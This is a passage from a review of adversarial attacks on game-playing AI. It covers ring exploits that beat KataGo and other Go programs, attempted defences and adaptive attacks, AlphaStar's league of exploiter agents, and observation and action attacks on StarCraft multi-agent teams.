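The same adversary, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary had not played either program before, and its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. In the online discussion of the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a member of the team pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best player would rank in the top 250. The adversary can't play ordinary Go anywhere near that level, so its wins are evidence that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's flaw.

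Wu added in the same discussion that he had run Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions containing rings, and all of them misjudged the positions badly. An adversary trained against one of these programs would probably win far more than 6% of its games, but these experiments didn't include such an adversary.

In separate work described by Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a private copy of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero had no search and 65% when it had 800 visits. Estimates of that victim's strength range from the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman, depending on the method.

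### A person carries out the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to capture rings without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there at the time, a version of KataGo run independently of the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

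Pelrine then gave the KGS program a handicap, which in Go means extra stones on the board before play begins. He won with handicaps of three, five and nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional who started with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

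Pelrine's wins show that the exploit is a general plan that a person can adapt to new positions, not one exact sequence of moves that a program could escape by varying its replies. They also show that an attacker who has learned the plan needs few practice games and no access to the victim's network. But the attacker does need some skill. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's level in Go to about that of an international master in chess and warns that most readers couldn't repeat his wins.

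### The adversary loses to beginners

A member of the team who was new to Go beat both the pass adversary and the ring adversary. Wang and colleagues also put the ring adversary on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended with a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The ring adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats humans, and a human beginner beats the ring adversary, which is the circle Wang and colleagues were looking for.

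The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of human play would have helped much, since their adversaries often did badly even against versions of KataGo they had not trained against.

### Is "superhuman" the right word?

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because they estimate its rating at about 4,500 Elo points with 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. No such program had played enough rated games against top professionals to measure its rating directly, so they inferred it from a chain of comparisons. The chain starts with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and continues through matches between programs.

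The chain depends on strength being transitive, meaning that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. The ring adversary violates that assumption, but it was trained to exploit a particular program's flaws. Ratings may still predict results well among players who aren't looking for such flaws.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program shouldn't be called superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it reliably. One commenter objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, using a sizeable fraction of KataGo's training budget, and that people had only copied it. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that where a player's ideas came from doesn't affect the score of a match. The commenter thought there had to be a limit, because it would be debatable whether someone had really beaten the chess champion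 Magnus Carlsen if they had found the winning line by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times.

The author answered that nobody can memorise a reply to every possible position, so a person has to learn something more general from a computer. Pelrine's games support this, because he used one idea on many different boards. The same commenter had also suggested that the flaw was specific to KataGo, but withdrew the suggestion after the team described its results against other programs.

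KataGo can be far stronger than any person in ordinary play and still lose to a person who knows its weakness. Much of the disagreement comes from using "superhuman" to mean both strength in ordinary play and resistance to such attacks. The games also differed from a match between people because KataGo didn't learn from its defeats. A human professional who lost a ring of stones this way would be unlikely to lose to the same trick in 14 of 15 games. The KataGo project began training against the exploit in December 2022, and the next section describes the results.

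### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5 (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

The time limits also favoured Shin. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could evaluate 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds. If each variation is one visit, that is more than six times the number of visits at which the ring adversary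 had won 97% of its games.

The match reports describe ordinary Go, with no captured rings of stones. Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the second game, he followed a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. He later cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and came out ahead in the resulting fight. In the third game, he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

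Unlike an exploit, Shin's handicap wins don't prove that KataGo made a mistake, because KataGo started from a losing position and could have lost even with perfect play. The games do help to measure the gap between KataGo and the best human player. Broadcast estimates put Shin about 18.5 points ahead at the start of each game. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo made up roughly 14 points in the second and 7 in the third. These figures are rough, since a player who is ahead often gives up points for safety, but they suggest that KataGo outplayed Shin even in the games it lost.

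Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin, but he beat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A specific flaw in KataGo can explain that result, but a difference in general skill can't. Shin's match doesn't show whether KataGo still has the flaw, because he didn't try to exploit it.

The match also doesn't show that people have caught up. Shin said before the first game that he had chosen two stones because people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Still, the gap may be smaller than many had assumed. The Korea Times reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Three games are too few to settle the right handicap, and Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two.

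## Have the defences built for Go programs held?

KataGo's developer and several researchers have tried to stop ring attacks. Each defence works well against the adversary it was designed for. But whenever researchers have trained a new adversary against the defended program (an adaptive attack), the adversary has learned to beat it.

Most of the evidence comes from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped find the ring exploit. They attacked KataGo's own defended networks, then built two more defences and attacked those too.

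### Why Go should be an easy case

An attacker who alters an Atari agent's observations can combine small changes to thousands of pixels, while a Go opponent can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points each turn. Go programs also play far better than people in ordinary games, so they would seem able to make some mistakes and still win.

Training an image classifier to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Go has no such conflict in principle, since a program that loses to fewer opponents is a better player. The defenders also started from a known flaw that is easy to explain to a beginner. The player whose stones form the ring should capture the small group inside it before the ring runs out of liberties.

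### What would count as robust?

In attacks that alter pixels, an agent has to withstand only changes within a set limit, called the perturbation budget. Go has no equivalent limit, because an opponent may play any legal move, and losing to a stronger player isn't a flaw. Tseng and colleagues therefore used three standards to judge robustness.

A program is human-robust if it never makes a losing blunder that a person would avoid. The precise definition uses an imaginary all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over because the person may not know when a superhuman program is about to go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones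 that are already lost, which could spoil a trap by accident.

A program's training-compute robustness is the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats it at a chosen rate while using no more computing per move than the program does. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an attack that needs less computing may exist. An attacker who repeated the program's entire training would have an equal player and win about half the games. A 50% win rate therefore never requires more computing than the program's own training, and an attack points to a weakness when it needs much less.

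Inference-compute robustness is how quickly extra search corrects the program's mistakes. Tseng and colleagues give the program more and more search, first against the adversary and then against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. If the program needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, extra search is a poor way to correct the flaw.

### Practice from ring positions

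KataGo's self-play seldom produces large rings, so in December 2022 the project began using hand-written positions, based on the ring adversary's strategy, to start 0.08% of its self-play games. As online players found other kinds of ring, the project added positions with those too, and the share of games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Without search, the 2022 network lost every game to the original adversary. By May 2023, a network with five months of the new training, also playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that adversary, according to the attackers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against this newer network. Tseng and colleagues report that the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

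Tseng and colleagues attacked a stronger network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They started with the adversary that had won 47% of its games and trained it further against a series of recent KataGo networks. The new adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had left fewer openings, so the adversary had to specialise.

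Another adversary exploited a flaw unrelated to rings. Its training started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to make rings, and it learned to make KataGo give away two stones. In this "gift" attack, KataGo adds a stone to one it already has on the board, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the positional superko rule forbids. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that the exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life.

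KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves those rules forbid. Even without the rule, the exchange would have gained KataGo nothing. The gift adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training the network. The adversary was less effective than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more deeply.

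KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the ring adversary's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It made a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training because practice games against KataGo with so much search had come to need a lot of compute, and the adversary's win rate had not levelled off by then.

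### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-written positions cover only flaws that somebody has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues tried to find flaws automatically by alternating attack and defence. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved network.

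During the defence half of each round, the network played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength. Training used both sides' moves from the self-play games but only the network's own moves from games against the adversary, so the adversary games provided 18 / (18 + 2 × 82), or about 10%, of the training moves. This share is much larger than in KataGo's main training, because Tseng and colleagues were more willing than KataGo's developer to give up some ordinary strength.

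The network soon beat each new adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because the games against them stayed in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play terrible Go.

The last adversary still won about 90% of games against the last network when the network searched little, 59% when it used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the adversary, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing as training the network.

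Every adversary in the series used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the group of stones inside, which the last adversary kept very small. A person would hardly notice these differences and would defend the same way each time. Training the network against one kind of ring didn't reliably help it against the next.

That last adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the network, which a real attacker might never see. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new one against only the final network, starting from the early version of the adversary that didn't yet make rings. It also learned to make rings. They call it the "atari" adversary, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many stones in that state while it builds a long ring. It won 81% of games at 512 visits and took about 5% as much compute to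 train as the network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its progress had stalled. Another new adversary, which started from the finished ring adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when the network searched more.

The nine rounds of training made the network more robust but weaker in ordinary play, although robustness and strength need not conflict in Go. The original, undefended network beat the final one in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits. Some of the loss in strength may come from simplifications in the experiment, which left out handicap games and several other features of KataGo's normal self-play.

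### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

In 2022, KataGo used a convolutional network, as did the other open-source programs that lost to ring attacks. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. David Wu proposed that the network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe that works for ordinary groups but fails for large ones. If so, a network that could relate distant points directly might not have this flaw.

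KataGo's network could already combine information from across the board. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that one of his first improvements on AlphaZero's design was to let a single layer gather information from the whole board. This made KataGo much stronger, but evidently didn't enable it to evaluate rings of stones correctly.

Each layer of a vision transformer can relate any point on the board to any other. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer one from scratch, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 search visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as "just shy of superhuman" with that much search.

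The original ring adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information doesn't have far to travel.

These results show that a Go program can have the flaw without a convolutional network. They don't show whether convolution makes the flaw worse or whether a much deeper transformer would avoid it. The training method is still a possible cause, because the transformer learned by self-play in much the same way as KataGo. Another possible cause is a more general limitation of deep networks.

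The experiment provides less evidence about how much computing the attack needed. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 processor), and adapting the existing adversary to it took another 409, or 73% as much. The same 409 GPU-days would have been about 1 or 2% of the computing used to train KataGo's networks, which took tens of thousands of GPU-days.

Ju, Wu and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Ring attacks succeeded 70.44% of the time against a convolutional network, but only 23.91% of the time against one with transformer blocks between its convolutional blocks. These figures are based on just 24 games, according to *ResTNet* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, and they come from an existing adversary that had not trained against the new design. KataGo's defended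 networks did better than this against old adversaries and then lost to new ones, so the new design still needs to be tested against an adversary trained to beat it.

### How much harder have attacks become?

The table gives the main results of Tseng and colleagues and two earlier ones for comparison. The cost column shows the adversary's training compute as a percentage of the defended network's, including the training of any adversary it started from. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo took more compute to train than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack is listed as 10% here instead of 14%.

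| Defended network | Adversary | Network's visits | Adversary's relative cost | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
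| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Every defence failed when judged by the human standard. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could respond correctly to the attacks virtually every time. Even the gift attack fails if the player doesn't offer the gift. A human expert also learned to carry out several of the attacks without a computer's help.

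The gift and atari adversaries soon lost their advantage as the network searched more, but the strongest ring adversaries kept theirs for longer. A defended network needed a larger increase in search to beat these ring adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. Still, the undefended 2022 network had lost 72% of its games with ten million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% with only 65,536. This suggests that search helps a defended network more, although the two networks faced different adversaries. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that ran the study, describes the December 2023 network as harder to attack but still not fully defended.

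Stopping a known attack takes very little compute. In the first of the nine rounds, the network's win rate against the original ring adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days of training, whereas the adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train. After all nine rounds, the only adversary that could regularly beat the network at 4,096 visits had taken 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times as many as the original. This is the best evidence that defence increases the compute needed for a new attack.

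KataGo's own defence looks weaker on this measure. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of those went into the earlier adversary it started from. The remaining 293 were 0.7% of the compute used to train the network. An attacker who already has a good adversary can apparently adapt it to a patched network with little extra compute.

Defenders also have to find attacks before they can train against them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the network to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, and they suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is under attack, whereas in these experiments it was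 fixed.

Wu calls the flaw "still unsolved" as a research problem and doubts that adding examples can fully fix it. He told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But rings can vary in size, liberties and surrounding groups, and he expects the network to still misjudge some combinations.

### KataGo's transformer networks

KataGo's networks have changed a great deal since those experiments. In May 2024 the project released its first network of a larger convolutional type. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because their modified copy of KataGo would have needed extra engineering to run it. In April 2026 the project began using an even larger network, trained by outside contributors, in its self-play.

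According to KataGo's log, the first official release to support transformers was version 1.17.0, on 29 July 2026. The project described transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and added the first ones to its main training run on 25 August. On 15 September, it reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the new networks were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems it was still trying to fix.

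The log contains no test against ring attacks, and none appears to have been published elsewhere as of early October 2026. The 2024 experiment is a reason to doubt that changing the architecture will remove the flaw. But its transformer was weaker than KataGo's convolutional networks at equal computing per move, while the new ones are stronger, so the two cases aren't closely comparable. A useful test would have to train an adversary against one of the new networks. Beating the old adversaries would show very little, since KataGo's convolutional networks could already do that in 2023.

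At least one top player still regards Go programs as exploitable. Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He described a deliberately chaotic style that gets the program to follow along until it collapses, and said it can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones. This sounds like the ring attack, which Pelrine had used to win at the same handicap. But Ke Jie was talking about Go programs in general, and his remark is not evidence about the transformers, which had not yet entered KataGo's main run.

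## How robust are StarCraft agents?

KataGo's developer began training it against ring attacks only after other people had discovered them. DeepMind looked for weaknesses in AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, from the start of reinforcement learning by training some agents only to find ways of beating the ones it wanted to keep.

### Strategies that beat one another in a circle

A StarCraft player doesn't have the resources to build every kind of unit at once, and each kind is strong against some units and weak against others. DeepMind's project summary, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares three units to rock-paper-scissors. Void Rays fly, so they beat Immortals, which can shoot only at ground targets. Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays but lose to Immortals. The table gives invented win rates for armies built around each unit.

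| Army | Against Void Rays | Against Stalkers | Against Immortals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void Rays | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Stalkers | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Immortals | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Suppose an agent that builds Void Rays trains by plain self-play. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so it learns to beat Void Rays with Stalkers. It then learns to beat Stalkers with Immortals, and Immortals with Void Rays. Each new version beats the previous one in 90% of games, but the fourth version is the same as the first.

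An agent that always builds the same army has an exploitability of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because some opponent wins 90% of games against it. If it picks one of the three armies at random each game, every opponent wins 50% of games and its exploitability is 0. Plain self-play doesn't lead to this mixture, because it rewards the agent only for beating its current copy.

Fictitious self-play trains an agent against all its past versions, chosen with equal probability. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of versions converges to a mixture that no opponent can exploit. But DeepMind found that fictitious self-play didn't produce strong StarCraft agents.

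Some strategies take much longer to learn than others, which makes the problem worse. An agent that already controls ground units well will lose more games at first if it tries flying units, so training discourages flying units before the agent has learned what they can do. The agent may later be unprepared for an opponent who uses them well.

### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how a league of agents addressed both problems. Every agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained in parallel for 44 days. The program regularly saved frozen copies, which stayed in the league as opponents. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 players.

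The league had three main agents, one for each StarCraft race (the sides a player can choose, each with its own units). Each main agent tried to beat everyone. Self-play made up 35% of its games, and another 50% were against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against old main agents that it could no longer beat and exploiters that had beaten main agents.

The league had three main exploiters, which trained only to beat the main agents. They resemble the adversarial policies used against KataGo, except that their victims kept learning. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the program added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation agent. The reset made the exploiter more likely to find a different weakness.

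Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against each player, or reached a time limit, the program added a copy of it to the league and then reset the exploiter with a probability of 25%. Neither kind of exploiter had to play well in general, because the purpose of both was to make the main agents prepare for their attacks. An exploiter could therefore rely on a surprise attack that a prepared opponent would easily stop.

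### Choosing the hardest opponents

A main agent doesn't meet all past players equally often. If it beats a player with probability x, the league chooses that player with a probability proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

The exponent p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three past players in 95%, 70% and 20% of games. Their weights are 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 0.3%, 12% and 87% of its games against the three. If it played all three equally often, a third of those games would be against an opponent it almost always beats.

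The rule also makes an agent train against rare exploits that barely affect its average win rate. Suppose a league contains 99 players that an agent always beats and one that always beats it with a surprise attack. The agent wins 99% of games against opponents chosen at random, so learning a defence would barely raise its win rate. The league's rule gives the 99 weaker players a weight of 0, so the agent plays only the one it can't beat.

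However, an agent may learn little from an opponent that is far too strong. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore weight opponents by f(x) = x(1 − x), which is largest for opponents they beat half the time. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of games against the current main agents also plays some games against their earlier versions. The KataGo attackers used a similar curriculum.

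### Which parts of the league mattered

Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the system in a simplified setting with one map, one race and a shorter training run. The table shows the main agents' Elo rating against a fixed set of test opponents, and how well the whole league does against another league when each uses its best mixture of players. A higher value on the second measure means the league is harder to exploit.

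| League | Main agents' Elo | League performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters improved both measures, but the improvement was much larger in the measure of exploitability. A rating alone can mislead. Plain self-play produced a strong agent that forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions. Its rating was 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 for self-play combined with the hardest-opponent rule. But Vinyals and colleagues also recorded each agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, and this averaged 46% over training for plain self-play and 71% for the combination.

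Human games mattered even more. An agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent at 418. During reinforcement learning, the main agents sometimes received extra reward for following an opening taken from a human game, and all agents were penalised when their action probabilities moved far from the imitation agent's. This kept them practising strategies they would otherwise have abandoned early.

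In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter. Each player in a cycle beat the next in at least 70% of games. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The newer main agents generally beat the older ones, so their training had mostly avoided such cycles.

The main exploiters also became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies not used in their training. Both results suggest the main agents became harder to exploit. But the exploiters had limited time to train, so their failures don't rule out a weakness that a longer search would find. KataGo's defended networks also beat the adversaries they had trained against, then lost to new ones.

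### What AlphaStar's ranking measured

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official online service, which rates players on a scale similar to Elo. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. This put them in the Grandmaster league, above 99.8% of ranked human players. Agents trained only to imitate human games averaged 3,699, above 84% of players.

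The final agents were limited in how quickly they could act and, much like a person, saw details of only part of the map at a time. They played 30 games with each race, under anonymous accounts, against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. These conditions gave a fair estimate of ordinary strength but prevented people from studying one agent and returning to exploit it. Vinyals and colleagues say the games don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

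The documented human wins don't show whether AlphaStar can be reliably exploited. In December 2018, an earlier version with fewer restrictions than the final one won all ten games against the professionals Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, although TLO wasn't playing his usual race. A prototype with a limited view of the map then lost a game to MaNa. One loss doesn't establish a repeatable exploit, especially against an early prototype. In DeepMind's summary of the final system, MaNa says he can still spot some of its weaknesses, but he doesn't describe a way to win reliably.

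Nobody has documented an equivalent of the ring attack against AlphaStar, but that doesn't show that AlphaStar is less exploitable than KataGo. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it, whereas the three final AlphaStar agents played only 90 games in total on Battle.net, against opponents who didn't know which account was AlphaStar's. Training an adversary against a frozen AlphaStar agent would be a much better test.

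### False reports and neutral bystanders

A league prepares an agent for different opponents, but not for false observations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained other StarCraft II agents to direct groups of military units on custom maps, then tested them with false observations. Each agent received an image of the map and 287 numbers describing the game. For each group of units, it chose between doing nothing and attacking one of nine areas.

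The attacker had the agent's weights and used FGSM to alter its observations. Even small perturbations seriously harmed agents trained with A3C or PPO. Partly trained agents appeared more resistant than fully trained ones, which counts against the suggestion from early research on Atari attacks that stronger agents may be more robust. However, a partly trained agent starts with a lower score, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that its network is less sensitive.

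An attacker may be able to disrupt an agent through neutral units, without altering its observations or playing on the opposing side. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such units while keeping the victims' policies fixed. The units took no direct part in the victims' battle, but they shared the map and could affect the victims indirectly by moving.

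The attackers couldn't see the victims' rewards or the whole game, so they couldn't train on the negative of the victims' score. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded the attackers when the victims took damage or were delayed in their task, both signs of failure. A network with memory estimated this reward from the part of the game that the neutral units could see.

The attack reduced victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps. It worked better when there were more neutral attackers and when the victims' task was harder. These results show that an agent can fail because of a party it has no reason to treat as an opponent. But the attacker must be able to add neutral units to the game, which isn't possible in an ordinary two-player match.

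### One misled unit can defeat a team

The four maps come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC. Its tasks are short battles in which a separate agent controls each allied unit and a scripted program controls the enemy. The agents don't build bases or manage an economy. They can share information during training, but in a battle each one acts only on what its unit can see nearby. SMAC results are therefore better evidence about cooperation than about AlphaStar's ability to play a full game.

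Many teams of agents train with QMIX, a method related to DQN. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a second network combines these estimates into a value for the team. Training rewards the whole team, so each agent learns to rely on the others.

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues exploited this dependence by misleading just one unit. They first used reinforcement learning to find the actions by that unit that would most reduce the team's reward while the other units kept their policies. They then altered the unit's observations to make it choose those actions. The later PA-AD attack on Atari agents works in two similar steps.

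Finding the perturbation was difficult because the unit received only 96 numbers, compared with 28,224 in an Atari observation. Changing one number, such as the unit's health, often raised or lowered the values of all its actions together, leaving their order unchanged. The attackers therefore changed two numbers at a time, choosing pairs that raised the value of the target action and lowered the total value of the others. If a small change failed, they tried a larger one.

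Some harmful actions had such low values that no permitted perturbation could make the unit choose them. The attackers therefore added a training penalty for targeting actions far in value from the unit's original choice, which gave them targets that were both harmful and achievable.

The attack reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% and its average reward from 20 to 9.4. The changes to the 96 inputs, each of which ranges from −1 to 1, added up to 8.3 on average, equivalent to moving about four inputs from one end of their range to the other. Relative to the size of the input, this is a much larger change than many of the Atari attacks needed. The attack also required the victim's weights, although its first step required only the ability to test actions in the game.

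### Coordinated attacks and robust training

Later attacks target several units. The Wolfpack attack, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2025, changes units' actions instead of their observations. It first makes one unit act badly, then targets others, such as those whose behaviour changes most in response. A team can often recover from one bad action if its other units adapt, so attacking those units prevents the recovery. The attack also predicts which moments in the battle will matter most.

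In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed an attack that stops parts of a team from coordinating. It divides the units into two groups and estimates how much each number in a unit's observation reveals about the other group's actions, a quantity called mutual information. It then sets the most informative numbers to zero, which in practice hides the other group from view.

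The attack also replaces some units' actions with those least connected to what the other group is doing. In a battle with eight marines on each side, for example, it makes marines retreat when they should advance and shoot. This interferes much more than slightly changing an observation, because the attacker can hide teammates and override a unit's choices.

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues used this attack to train more robust teams, a method they call IBAL. The program chooses the two groups at random at the start of each training battle, and the attack changes the team's actions more often as the team wins more. Trained teams learned to compensate for disrupted coordination. In one battle, when a marine became vulnerable, a healthier one moved forward to protect the front line. In another, injured units walked towards a medical craft that the attack had driven away.

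The table shows average win rates in the battle with eight marines on each side. Each row corresponds to a different way of training the team.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Against FGSM | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| Against Wolfpack | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| IBAL | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% |

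Each form of robust training did best against the attack it had trained on, but IBAL also came close to the best result against the other attacks. The team trained against Wolfpack won only 13.5% of battles under the new attack, although it had looked robust in the earlier tests.

This comparison also gives reason for caution about IBAL. Lee and colleagues tested it against its own kind of attack with new random seeds, which checks that the team hasn't memorised particular attacks. But they didn't design a new attack to beat the finished IBAL teams. Such an adaptive attack might expose another weakness, as the interaction-breaking attack did for the teams trained against Wolfpack.

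### Teams that learn one fixed battle

On each original SMAC map, every battle starts with the same units in the same positions, so a team can do well by learning a fixed routine instead of responding to what it sees. Ellis and colleagues, who created the revised benchmark SMACv2, found that policies reacting to little more than the current timestep could win some of the original battles. Memorised button presses had worked in Atari games because of the same kind of predictability.

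SMACv2 changes the units and their starting positions from battle to battle. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, ordinary QMIX won between 45% and 61% of battles on three SMACv2 maps, compared with more than 92% on six original SMAC maps. On the same three SMACv2 maps, IBAL won between 52% and 78% without an attack and between 33% and 50% under the interaction-breaking attack. These teams had trained on SMACv2 itself, so their lower scores show that the new battles are harder to learn, but not how much worse a team trained on one fixed battle would do if the units or positions changed.

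A different test comes closer to measuring that loss. Lee and colleagues disabled one marine in teams that had trained with eight. Ordinary QMIX's win rate fell from 92.8% to 13.3%, while IBAL still won 87.0% of its battles. Losing a marine makes the battle harder, but IBAL's result shows that seven marines can usually win, so most of QMIX's failure must come from how its units play without their teammate. In the battle with three marines on each side, IBAL won only 25.0% after losing one and QMIX won none. That result is weaker evidence about overfitting, because two marines may have little chance against three however well they play.

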